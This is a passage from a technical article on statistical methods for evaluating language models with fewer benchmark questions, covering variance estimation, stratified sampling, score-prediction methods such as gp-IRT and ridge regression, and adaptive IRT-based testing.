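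Repeating a few questions also helps estimate how precise the score is. After one full run, the first part of the variance is zero, but the second part can't be estimated from a single answer per question. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, therefore propose running every task once and repeating a random selection. With 880 tasks and a budget of 1,100 outputs, 220 tasks get a second run. If the two results agree for all 220 tasks, a simple version of their 95% interval extends about 1 point to each side of the score, while a guaranteed 95% interval calculated without repeats extends 4.6 points. They tested a refined version on recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. It was narrower on average than the interval from 1,100 randomly chosen outputs in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

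These intervals are wide because they hold for any pattern of answers. We can get a rougher estimate by counting how often two answers to the same question disagree. This happens with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the disagreement rate estimates the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If 44 of the 220 pairs disagree, that average is about 0.10, and the standard error of one full run over the 880 tasks is 1.1 points. If all the variance could be randomness, we would have to assume a standard error of 1.7 points for a model with 60% accuracy.

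### How large the two parts are in practice

The first row of the next table comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran 16 models five times on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. They left two models with inconsistent settings out of the summary. The other rows are approximations calculated from the scores and standard errors that Zhang and colleagues report for 50 answers per question. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

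| Benchmark | Models | Temperature | Share of single-answer variance due to differences between questions | Most that repeats could reduce the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems | 14 | 0.3 | 59% to 95% | 2% to 23% |
| IFEval | 4 | 0.7 | 59% to 71% | 16% to 23% |
| GSM8K | 4 | 0.7 | 49% to 63% | 21% to 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 0.7 | 44% to 84% | 8% to 33% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 4 | 0.7 | 25% to 61% | 22% to 50% |

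The last column applies to accuracy on questions of this kind in general. For the median model on the LeetCode problems, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14%, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution describes success rates well on many benchmarks. This distribution puts most questions near 0% or 100%. It implies that differences in difficulty and randomness between runs each contribute half of the variance, which is near the middle of the range in the table.

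The split depends on the temperature. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, randomness between answers was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 but the smaller part at 0.2, while the total stayed similar. So lowering the temperature to get a steadier score is a mistake, as Miller argues. Suppose a model's success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating questions no longer helps. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. If the success rates are instead spread evenly from 33% to 100%, expected accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

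For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This probability is pᵢ, so a single call per question removes the second part of the variance.

To measure the split, an evaluator can ask a sample of questions several times. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes collecting ten answers to each of 100 questions, then applying Miller's rule. Under this rule, the evaluator raises K, the number of answers per question, until the remaining randomness is much smaller than the variance between questions. The rule shows when further repeats stop helping, but not whether spending the same money on new questions would help more. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three answers per problem were enough for a rough estimate of the split.

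The calculation needs a correction when K, the number of answers per question, is small. If the true success rate is 60% on every question, the observed rates from five answers per question will still have a variance of 0.048, which could be mistaken for a difference in difficulty. To correct for this, the evaluator averages K/(K − 1) × (observed rate) × (1 − observed rate) over the questions, which estimates the variance of a single answer to a given question, and subtracts 1/K of that average from the variance of the observed rates.

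Treating repeated answers to the same problem as if they came from different problems gives a wrong interval, both for accuracy on the problems tested and for accuracy on new problems of the same kind. For GPT-4.1, treating Zhou and colleagues' 495 answers this way would give a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 4.1 points for the 99 problems tested and 18.2 points for new problems.

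### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this confusion in February 2026 in report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators should say which of the two they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model, and disclose its assumptions.

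NIST presents generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) as one promising option but does not require them. The basic GLMM for right-or-wrong answers is the one-parameter IRT formula with question difficulties treated as random draws from a bell curve. Fitting it to repeated answers estimates the models' abilities, the questions' difficulties and the split between the two kinds of variance in one analysis.

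Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the usual standard error gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide, because it included differences between questions as error. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals were valid, repeated answers narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. The GLMM's gain depends on its added assumptions, which the evaluator has to check. For a single model with a plain random sample of questions, averaging each question's answers and computing the standard error from those averages requires fewer assumptions.

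Tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the sampling error comes from differences between questions and how much comes from inconsistent results on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on each question were more consistent in the table task, but accuracy varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task, while adding questions would reduce it more on the table task.

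### Stratified sampling

An evaluator who knows in advance how questions differ in difficulty can use those differences to reduce the error. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the benchmark into groups (strata), here by difficulty, draws questions at random from each, and weights the accuracy in each stratum by its share of the benchmark. This prevents the subset from containing too many easy questions by chance. If W is a stratum's share of the benchmark, p the model's accuracy in it and n the number of questions drawn from it, the variance of the estimate on a large benchmark with one answer per question is the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the strata.

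Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the subset as it has of the benchmark. Optimal allocation, also called Neyman allocation, draws more from strata where results are less predictable, in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)). Suppose a benchmark has three equal strata in which the model's accuracy is 95%, 70% and 25%:

| Method | Questions from each stratum, out of 100 | Standard error, in points | Questions needed to match 100 simple random ones |
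|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | left to chance | 4.8 | 100 |
| Proportional allocation | 33, 33 and 34 | 3.9 | 64 |
| Optimal allocation | 20, 41 and 39 | 3.7 | 59 |

The overall accuracy is 63.3%, so a simple random sample has a variance of 0.633 × 0.367, or 0.232, per question. Proportional allocation leaves only the average variance within the strata, which is (0.0475 + 0.21 + 0.1875)/3, or 0.148. This reduces the variance by 36%, so the evaluator needs 36% fewer questions for the same sampling error.

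If every question has a success rate of 60%, dividing the questions into strata cannot reduce the sampling error. But if the model always solves 600 questions and never solves the other 400, and the evaluator could tell which were which, one question from each group would give the exact score. So when the model answers each question once, a benchmark of varied and known difficulty needs fewer questions than a uniform one, which is the reverse of the original claim.

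Optimal allocation requires the weights. In the example, a plain average over its 100 questions would give 57% instead of 63%. Optimal allocation also depends on the accuracies that the test is meant to measure, so nobody can apply it directly, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

One solution is to run a pilot. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark system for Chinese language models, first runs 5% of each stratum to estimate the model's variance there. It then allocates the remaining questions, dividing each stratum's optimal number by the square root of its cost per question so that strata with expensive questions get fewer. If a model answers all ten pilot questions in a stratum correctly, however, the estimated variance is zero and the stratum would get no more questions. Adding one correct and one wrong answer to each stratum's pilot results before estimating the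 variance prevents this. Many evaluators can skip the pilot, since optimal allocation saves only five more questions than proportional allocation in the example.

### Strata based on other models

Evaluators usually form strata before they know how the target model performs, so they use reference models' failure rates. If these strata don't separate the target's easy questions from its hard ones well, the weighted score is still correct on average, but the gain in precision is smaller. In the next table, the reference models score 95%, 70% and 25% in three strata of equal size. The target model has an overall accuracy of 63.3% in every row, and the evaluator draws 100 questions.

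| Target's accuracy in the three strata | Standard error of a simple random sample, in points | Proportional allocation | Allocation optimal for the reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 70%, 25% | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 80%, 65%, 45% | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 63.3% in each | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

In the second row, the saving from proportional allocation falls from 36% to 9% of the questions. In the third row, proportional allocation is still no worse than a simple random sample, but the reference models' optimal allocation is worse. That allocation can do worse still when one stratum is almost trivial for the reference models. If they score 99% in the easiest stratum, their optimal allocation draws only ten of the 100 questions from it. The accuracy estimate for a target that scores 75%, 65% and 50% in the three strata would then have a standard error of 5.7 points, because only ten answers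 represent a third of the benchmark.

Stratifying also helps less when the target is much stronger than the reference models. If the target scores 99%, 95% and 80% in the three strata, proportional allocation saves only 8%. Question writers' difficulty labels can be a poor substitute for model results. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the labels and how hard the questions were for the 22 models. Chemistry questions were harder for those models than physics or biology questions, so strata based on subject might work better on that benchmark.

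In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) group questions into strata by how much a single weaker model's answers vary over ten attempts at each question. They draw more questions from the strata where the answers vary more. Across several benchmarks, this reduced the average squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling and saved 22.9% of the grading budget on average. They also add a constant to each stratum's estimated spread, which keeps the sampling rates of any two strata within a factor of 1.67 of each other and protects against the kind of loss described above.

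An alternative that weighted each question separately did worse than simple random sampling. When the weaker model was confident about a question but the target was uncertain, that question was unlikely to be sampled and got a very large weight if it was. Liu and colleagues' method also needs 30,000 answers from the weaker model for a 3,000-question benchmark, so it suits tests where the target's answers or expert grading are expensive.

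An evaluator who has already drawn a simple random subset can still reweight the results by difficulty band, which statisticians call post-stratification. Qiu did this for 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, measuring difficulty by other systems' solve rates. The standard error fell from 7.1 points to about 5.5, so reweighting would give the same precision with about 40% fewer tasks. Many of those systems share agents or underlying models, so the gain may be smaller for a new system that resembles none of them.

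## Predicting the full score from a few questions and earlier models' results

Reweighting by difficulty uses earlier models' results only to correct for a sample with too many easy or hard questions. Those results can also help predict a new model's answers to questions it hasn't been asked, because models tend to solve the same questions. If every earlier model that solved one chemistry question also solved two others, a new model's answer to the first is a good predictor of its answers to the other two.

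In a prediction method, the evaluator first selects a subset of the benchmark's questions, either at random or using earlier results, and runs the target model on it. The evaluator then uses a rule learned from the reference models' results to predict the target model's score on the full benchmark.

### Clustering questions by who solves them

A method called Anchor Points sorts similar questions into groups and asks one question from each. Its original version compared questions by how confident models were in the right answer. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted it to right-or-wrong results:

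1. Describe each question by its column in the response matrix, which lists the models that solved it.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to sort the questions into as many groups as the subset will have questions.
3. Run the target model on the most central question in each group.
4. Average the results, weighting each question by its group's share of the benchmark.

In the invented table from the first section, Q1 and Q4 each differ from Q2 in only one model's result, so Q2 can represent all three. Q3 can represent Q5 for the same reason, and Q6 represents only itself. The weights are therefore 3/6 for Q2, 2/6 for Q3 and 1/6 for Q6. Model A solves Q2 and Q3, so its predicted score is 83%. Model C solves only Q2 and gets 50%, and Model D solves only Q3 and gets 33%. All three predictions match the full-benchmark scores. Model B's predicted score is also 83%, but its true score is 67% because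 it fails Q4, which the prediction counts as solved because Model B solves Q2.

These four models also determined the groups, so the groups may fit a new model less well. The risk is greatest for the hardest questions. If every reference model failed the same 200 questions, those questions have identical columns, and a single question may represent them all. A stronger model would then get credit for all 200 if it solved that question and for none of them if it didn't.

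### Learning the weights by regression

An evaluator can choose the weights that best predict the reference models' full-benchmark scores, instead of deriving the weights from group sizes. Suppose there are eight reference models and the evaluator can ask the target model only two questions, X and Y. The table sorts the reference models by their results on X and Y.

| X | Y | Full scores of the two reference models | Plain average of X and Y | Regression prediction |
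|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 38%, 42% | 0% | 40% |
| wrong | right | 46%, 50% | 50% | 48% |
| right | wrong | 62%, 66% | 50% | 64% |
| right | right | 70%, 74% | 100% | 72% |

The rule with the smallest squared errors starts at 40% and adds 24 points if a model solves X and 8 if it solves Y. For a new model that solves X and fails Y, the rule predicts 64% and the plain average is 50%. The model's full-benchmark score is 67%.

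The regression has two advantages over the plain average here. It never predicts an extreme such as 0% or 100%, because all the reference models scored between 38% and 74%. It also gives X three times the weight of Y, instead of weighting them equally, because solving X goes with a much higher full score.

With 50 questions and only 30 reference models, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce the reference scores perfectly, and many of them predict new models badly. Ridge regression solves this by penalizing large weights. It minimizes

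sum of (full score − predicted score)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

A larger λ shrinks the weights toward zero. In the example, λ = 1 reduces them from 24 and 8 points to 16 and 5.3, so the predictions range only from 45% to 67%. To choose λ, the evaluator can leave out one reference model at a time, predict its score from the others, and keep the λ that gives the smallest errors.

### Selection and prediction with item response theory

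Maia Polo and colleagues' own method, the usual starting point for later work, replaces the columns of the response matrix with IRT parameters. They fit a two-parameter model in which ability can have several dimensions, so two questions count as similar if they have similar difficulty and require similar abilities. This describes each question with at most 16 numbers, instead of one for every reference model. The evaluator clusters the questions by these numbers and asks one from each cluster.

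To predict the score, the evaluator keeps the question parameters fixed and estimates the target's ability from its answers. Each question the target has answered counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not. Each remaining question counts as the probability, under the IRT model, that the target would answer it correctly. The predicted score is the average of these values over the whole benchmark.

This prediction varies little from subset to subset, but it can be consistently wrong if the IRT formula does not fit. The cluster-weighted average has the opposite problem, since it varies more but depends less on the formula. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore combine them in a method called gp-IRT:

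combined score = λ × (cluster-weighted average) + (1 − λ) × (IRT prediction)

Here λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the ridge penalty. If v is the variance of the first estimate and b is the typical bias of the second, the expected squared error is about λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is smallest when λ = b² / (b² + v). With a variance of 0.0021 for 100 random questions and a bias of 2 points, λ is 0.16, so the IRT prediction gets most of the weight. For clustered questions, the researchers assume a quarter of that variance, which raises λ to 0.43. They estimate the bias by fitting the IRT model to half of the reference models and predicting the rest.

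In a test of the method on MMLU, three quarters of 395 models from a public leaderboard served as reference models. With 100 of about 14,000 questions, the average error was under 2 points, and it stayed below 4 points for all but one of 99 randomly chosen target models. If a model's accuracy on the full benchmark is 70%, its accuracy on 100 random questions differs from that by about 3.7 points on average. Reducing this error to 1.9 points would take about 370 questions.

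In two of their tests, Maia Polo and colleagues used target models that differed from the reference models. The method still worked well when the targets were the newest quarter of the models. It was only slightly worse for 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance, while clustering by right and wrong answers became clearly less accurate. But a newer model on a public leaderboard isn't necessarily stronger than the older ones, since many entries are small models or variants. They warned that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause errors, and recommended updating the chosen questions regularly.

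A later method, metabench, divides the range of abilities into intervals and picks the most informative question for each. It reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their questions, but its IRT model used results from more than 5,000 models, and few benchmarks have results from thousands of models. According to *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), metabench's developers noted that an IRT model based on only about 300 models is probably poorly fitted.

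### Selecting for high relevance and low redundancy

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats the choice of questions as a standard statistical problem. The questions are thousands of possible predictors, and the task is to find a small set of them that best predicts the full score.

Their selection method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two questions, it is

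I(X, Y) = sum of p(x, y) × log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

The sum covers the four combinations of right and wrong, and each probability is the share of reference models with that result. If results on the two questions are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y) and the mutual information is zero.

A question's relevance is its mutual information with the full score. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the questions already chosen. The method starts with the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.6 and a redundancy of 0.6, while another has 0.4 and 0.1. Their ratios are 1 and 4, so the method adds the second, even though the first is more informative on its own.

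Bowyer and colleagues predict the full score with a form of ridge regression that also considers pairs of questions. Solving both questions in a pair can therefore add more or less to the predicted score than the sum of their separate weights. This method also improved predictions with other ways of choosing questions, including Anchor Points.

The selected questions are mostly of medium difficulty, so the evaluator has to use the regression instead of a plain average. With only 15 reference models, the method could not reliably identify informative questions, and its errors were higher than gp-IRT's.

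### Choosing questions by their content

All the selection methods so far need a response matrix, which new or private benchmarks don't have. Scales++ instead selects questions by what they demand of a model. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. The evaluator then compresses the ratings to three dimensions, clusters the questions, and asks one from each cluster.

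Bean and colleagues make two predictions. The first is the cluster-weighted average. For the second, they use the target model's answers to estimate how its chance of success falls as a question's rating rises on each scale, then apply the results to the remaining questions. They combine the two predictions with the same kind of formula as gp-IRT. A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, uses ratings from a small neural network instead of GPT-4o.

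They tested these methods on six benchmarks with 28,659 questions in total, predicting the scores of the 95 newest of 395 leaderboard models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Questions run | Plain average, random questions | gp-IRT | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 72 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| about 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| about 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

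Scales++ has a clear advantage only with the smallest subset. With 143 questions or more, gp-IRT does worse than a plain average, despite using the results of 300 earlier models.

Rating the questions took 16 calls to GPT-4o per question, or about 459,000 in all. Bean and colleagues compare this with running 300 reference models on every question, which would take more than 18 times as many calls. An evaluator who can download the reference results doesn't need to do either.

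They also tried Scales++ on Humanity's Last Exam with six recent models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random questions. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They released the subsets that had predicted best for these six models, so the errors for a new model will probably be larger.

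Another content-based method relies only on how similar the questions' text is. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then choose the largest possible subset in which no two questions are too similar in meaning. In their test of 66 models on four benchmarks, random subsets of the same size gave rankings slightly closer to the full rankings on average.

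A likely reason is that removing similar questions changes the mix of topics. In one MMLU-Pro subset, the share of mathematics fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. The plain average over such a subset estimates a score that weights topics differently from the full benchmark. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that questions with similar text tend to share a topic and a level of difficulty, but that one can't simply replace another.

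### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), gives the most thorough comparison. They collected complete results for 18 language benchmarks and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with 83 to 448 models per benchmark. In each of 100 trials, they randomly chose three quarters of the models as reference models and treated the rest as targets, predicting each target's full score from its answers to only 50 questions. They measured the average absolute difference between predicted and true scores.

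They then repeated the experiment with the weakest half of the models as reference models and the strongest 30% as targets, so that every target was stronger than the reference models. The table gives the errors in percentage points, averaged over the 19 benchmarks.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
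| Ridge regression, random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Ridge regression, best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Joint optimization of subset and weights | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, cluster weights | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| IRT prediction | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
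| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Lasso is a regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so it selects the questions and learns the weights in one step. Principal component analysis fills in the target model's missing results using a few underlying patterns, on the assumption that these patterns explain the whole response matrix.

For similar targets, ridge regression on random questions, the simplest learned method, reduced the error by 37% on average, compared with 30% for gp-IRT, the best of the earlier methods. (These percentages are averages over the benchmarks, so they differ slightly from what the table's averages imply.) Picking the best of 10,000 random subsets raised the reduction only to 42%, so most of the benefit came from learning how to predict the score rather than from choosing the questions. Fitting the regression on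 ImageNet took 0.02 seconds, compared with 29 minutes for gp-IRT.

In Zhang and colleagues' averages, ridge regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average with 100. For similar targets, regression with 50 questions was as accurate as a plain average of about 130 random questions. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that a plain average with twice as many questions beats every method, even for similar targets.

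### When the target is stronger than every reference model

For stronger target models, the ranking of the methods reversed, and nine of the ten alternatives had larger errors than the plain average. Ridge regression, which had been among the best, had an error three times as large. Asking four times as many questions reduced this error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so most of it is bias rather than chance in which questions were drawn.

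In the example with questions X and Y, the rule can't predict a score above 72%, so it underestimates a new model with a true score of 90% by at least 18 points. The ridge penalty makes this bias worse by pulling predictions toward the reference models' average. A question that every reference model failed gets a weight of zero because it can't help explain the differences between their scores, so a stronger model gets no credit for solving it. Bowyer and colleagues saw a milder version of this bias even among similar models, with predictions too high for the weakest and too low for the strongest.

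The IRT methods and the weighted version of Anchor Points failed less badly, perhaps partly because they count the target's own answers directly. IRT can also assign the target a higher ability than any reference model has, although its difficulty estimates for questions that no reference model solved are mostly guesswork.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the errors depended more generally on how similar the target was to the reference models. They measured similarity by how often the models were right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For nearly every method, errors tended to be larger for less similar targets. The plain average uses no reference models and, as we would expect, showed no such pattern.

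This failure matters because evaluators often want to test a model precisely because it may be better than all earlier ones.

### A corrected estimator

Only one method beat the plain average for stronger targets. Statisticians call it augmented inverse propensity weighting, and it works as follows:

1. Run the target on n questions drawn at random from the benchmark's N questions.
2. Use these n results to learn a rule that predicts the target's result on a question from the reference models' results on the same question.
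3. Apply the rule to all N questions.
4. Calculate the corrected score:

corrected score = A + ((N − n) / N) × (P_rest − P_asked)

A is the target's plain average on the n questions. P_asked is the average prediction for those questions, and P_rest is the average prediction for the others.

Suppose a model solves 90% of 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. The average prediction is 70% for these 50 questions and 66% for the other 950. This suggests that the 50 questions are slightly easier than the rest, so the formula subtracts 0.95 × 4, or 3.8 points, and the corrected score is 86.2%. The predictions are about 20 points too low for this model, but this doesn't affect the corrected score because the same shortfall appears in both averages and cancels out.

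The corrected score is right on average even when the predictions are useless. In a random draw, the chosen questions have the same average prediction as the rest, apart from chance, so the difference in the formula is zero on average. The corrected score therefore has the same expected value as the plain average, which is already right on average. Learning the rule from the same n answers adds a small bias, which disappears as n grows. The argument fails if the evaluator selects the questions by clustering or relevance, because the difference then no longer averages to zero.

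The quality of the predictions affects only how precise the estimate is. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results, the correction can reduce the estimate's variance by a fraction of up to about ρ² when the subset is a small share of the benchmark. A correlation of 0.5 can cut the variance by up to about 25% and the typical error by 13%.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the correction reduced the average error by 30% for similar targets, about as much as doubling the number of questions would. For stronger targets, it reduced the error by 13%, equivalent to asking about 65 random questions instead of 50. This smaller reduction appeared on 18 of the 19 benchmarks but fell to 2% with 200 questions. The researchers attribute the decline to small benchmarks, where 200 questions are a large share of the total.

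### Whether newer methods handle stronger models

Bowyer and colleagues developed their method for targets that resemble the reference models, such as successive versions of a model in training. They also tested it on less similar targets, using 30 reference models and 10% of the questions in each of seven leaderboard benchmarks. In one test, none of the reference models came from the targets' model family. In two others, the targets were the strongest 30% of models, and the reference models came from the weakest 70% in one test and the weakest 50% in the other. The table gives average errors in points, with less weight on benchmarks where models' scores vary more.

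| Method | Similar targets | New model family | Stronger targets, references from weakest 70% | Stronger targets, references from weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and redundancy, regression with pairs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Plain average, random questions | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Corrected estimator | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

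Predictions were almost as accurate when the target model came from a new family, in a test on six of the seven benchmarks. They were much less accurate when the target was stronger than the reference models, even when those included every model below the top 30%. In that case, the method that worked best for targets similar to the reference models had more than twice the error of the plain average. The corrected estimator did best for stronger targets, but its small advantage over the plain average could be due to chance.

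This independent test agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results, although both studies used much of the same leaderboard data. It also suggests that evaluators should worry less about who made a model than about whether it is better than the reference models.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, by Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), instead uses the text of models' answers. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares models by their answers to similar questions. It places models with similar answers close together on a map and predicts the target model's score from its position. The models don't need to have answered the same questions, which is useful for incomplete archives such as OpenEval.

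With one question from each of 18 tasks, the map's average error for a task's score was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the plain average. With eight questions per task, the plain average was slightly better, at 9.2 points against 10.9, but combining the map with other predictions reduced the error to 7.3. On a second collection of 16 tasks, the map alone was better than the plain average even with eight questions, at 6.0 points against 8.1. Helm and colleagues also prove that their method needs fewer questions than older ones under certain conditions. One condition is that the target model comes from the same population as the reference models, so the proof doesn't guarantee this advantage for a target stronger than all of them.

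Scales++ avoids the problem in principle because it uses no earlier models' results. Its test on Humanity's Last Exam included some of the strongest models available at the time, but it covered only six models, too few to show how the error changes with ability.

### When a prediction is worth using

Prediction is most useful to an evaluator who tests many similar models and can download a response matrix. Creating a new matrix is rarely worthwhile. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 30 reference models would have to give 30,000 answers. If regression on 50 questions is as accurate as averaging 130 random ones, each target model needs 80 fewer answers, so it takes about 375 targets to make up for the answers used to create the matrix. A developer who tests hundreds of versions of a model might reach that number, but someone who evaluates a few new releases would do better to ask each one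 more questions.

The downloaded results must also come from tests run in the same way. Ling and colleagues advise using the same prompts, model settings, agent software and graders for the full and the reduced evaluation. Otherwise, the prediction rule may treat the effect of a different prompt as a difference in ability.

Before relying on a rule, an evaluator can use their own data to repeat the test on stronger models. They set aside the strongest reference models, learn the rule from the others, and predict the scores of the models they set aside. If the predictions are consistently too low, they will probably also be too low for the next model that sets a record. Setting aside models at random cannot reveal this problem.

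A randomly drawn subset is the safest choice for the first step, because the evaluator can calculate the plain average, the regression prediction and the corrected score from the same answers. The regression prediction is reasonable if the target's plain average is within the range of the reference models' averages on those questions. If the target scores higher than all of them, or solves several questions that they all failed, the evaluator should report the plain average or the corrected score. The formulas in the earlier sections give the standard error of the plain average. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately the standard deviation of the prediction errors on the n questions, divided by √n and multiplied by √(1 − n/N). This estimate is somewhat too small if the evaluator learned the prediction rule from the same answers, so it is better to calculate each question's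 prediction error with a rule learned from the other questions.

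## Choosing questions during the test and stopping early

The prediction methods in the previous section use questions chosen before the target model takes the test. An evaluator can instead choose each question based on the model's answers so far, and decide during the test when to stop.

### An adaptive test in three rounds

Educational testers developed adaptive testing to avoid asking people questions that are far too easy or too hard for them. For a language model, it works like this:

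1. Estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the reference models' results.
2. Start with a guess at the target model's ability, usually 0, the reference models' average.
3. Ask the question that is most informative about a model of that ability.
4. Update the ability estimate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the question budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Under the two-parameter IRT model, the information a question provides is

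information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, so the best questions are sharply discriminating and about as difficult as the model is able. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the questions asked.

The table gives the information from five invented questions at each round's ability estimate.

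| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Round 1 (ability 0) | Round 2 (ability 0.52) | Round 3 (ability 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| K | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | already asked | already asked |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| M | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.80 | already asked |
| N | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The evaluator asks K first, and the model gets it right. One correct answer alone would imply an infinite ability, so the software also uses a prior assumption that abilities follow a bell curve, here with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is then 0.52, the ability that best fits both the bell curve and the correct answer. M is now the most informative question, so the evaluator asks it next. The model gets it right, and the estimate rises to 1.10. The model then gets N wrong, and the estimate falls to 1.00. At that ability, the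 three questions provide a total information of 1.84, so the standard error is 0.74.

L is never the best choice. Its difficulty matches the starting ability exactly, but it discriminates so weakly that even M, a much harder question, is more informative in the first round.

### Where the savings come from

Choosing questions whose difficulty matches the model's ability saves few questions by itself. Suppose every question has a discrimination of 1, and half have a difficulty of −1 and half a difficulty of 1. For a model with an ability of 0, each question's information is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly matched question, so perfect matching would reduce the number of questions needed by only 21%. By contrast, doubling a matched question's discrimination quadruples its information.

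Adaptive tests therefore save the most questions on benchmarks where a few questions discriminate much better than the rest. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues found large differences in discrimination on several safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, fewer than ten of the 5,694 questions were enough to rank ten new models in an order that correlated above 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark. The reduction was smaller on a medical benchmark of 2,815 questions. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical error in estimated ability of 0.40 after 50 adaptive questions and 0.51 after 50 random ones, so 50 adaptive questions give about the same precision as 80 random ones.

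The weakness of this approach is that discrimination is hard to estimate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions, and estimated the discrimination of those questions again with the other half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the second estimate was only 28% of the first, because the selection favored questions whose first estimates were too high by chance. When the researchers fitted the IRT model with assumptions that pull extreme values toward typical ones, the figure was 68%. Anyone building an adaptive test should make the same split before trusting the discrimination values.

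### Fluid Benchmarking

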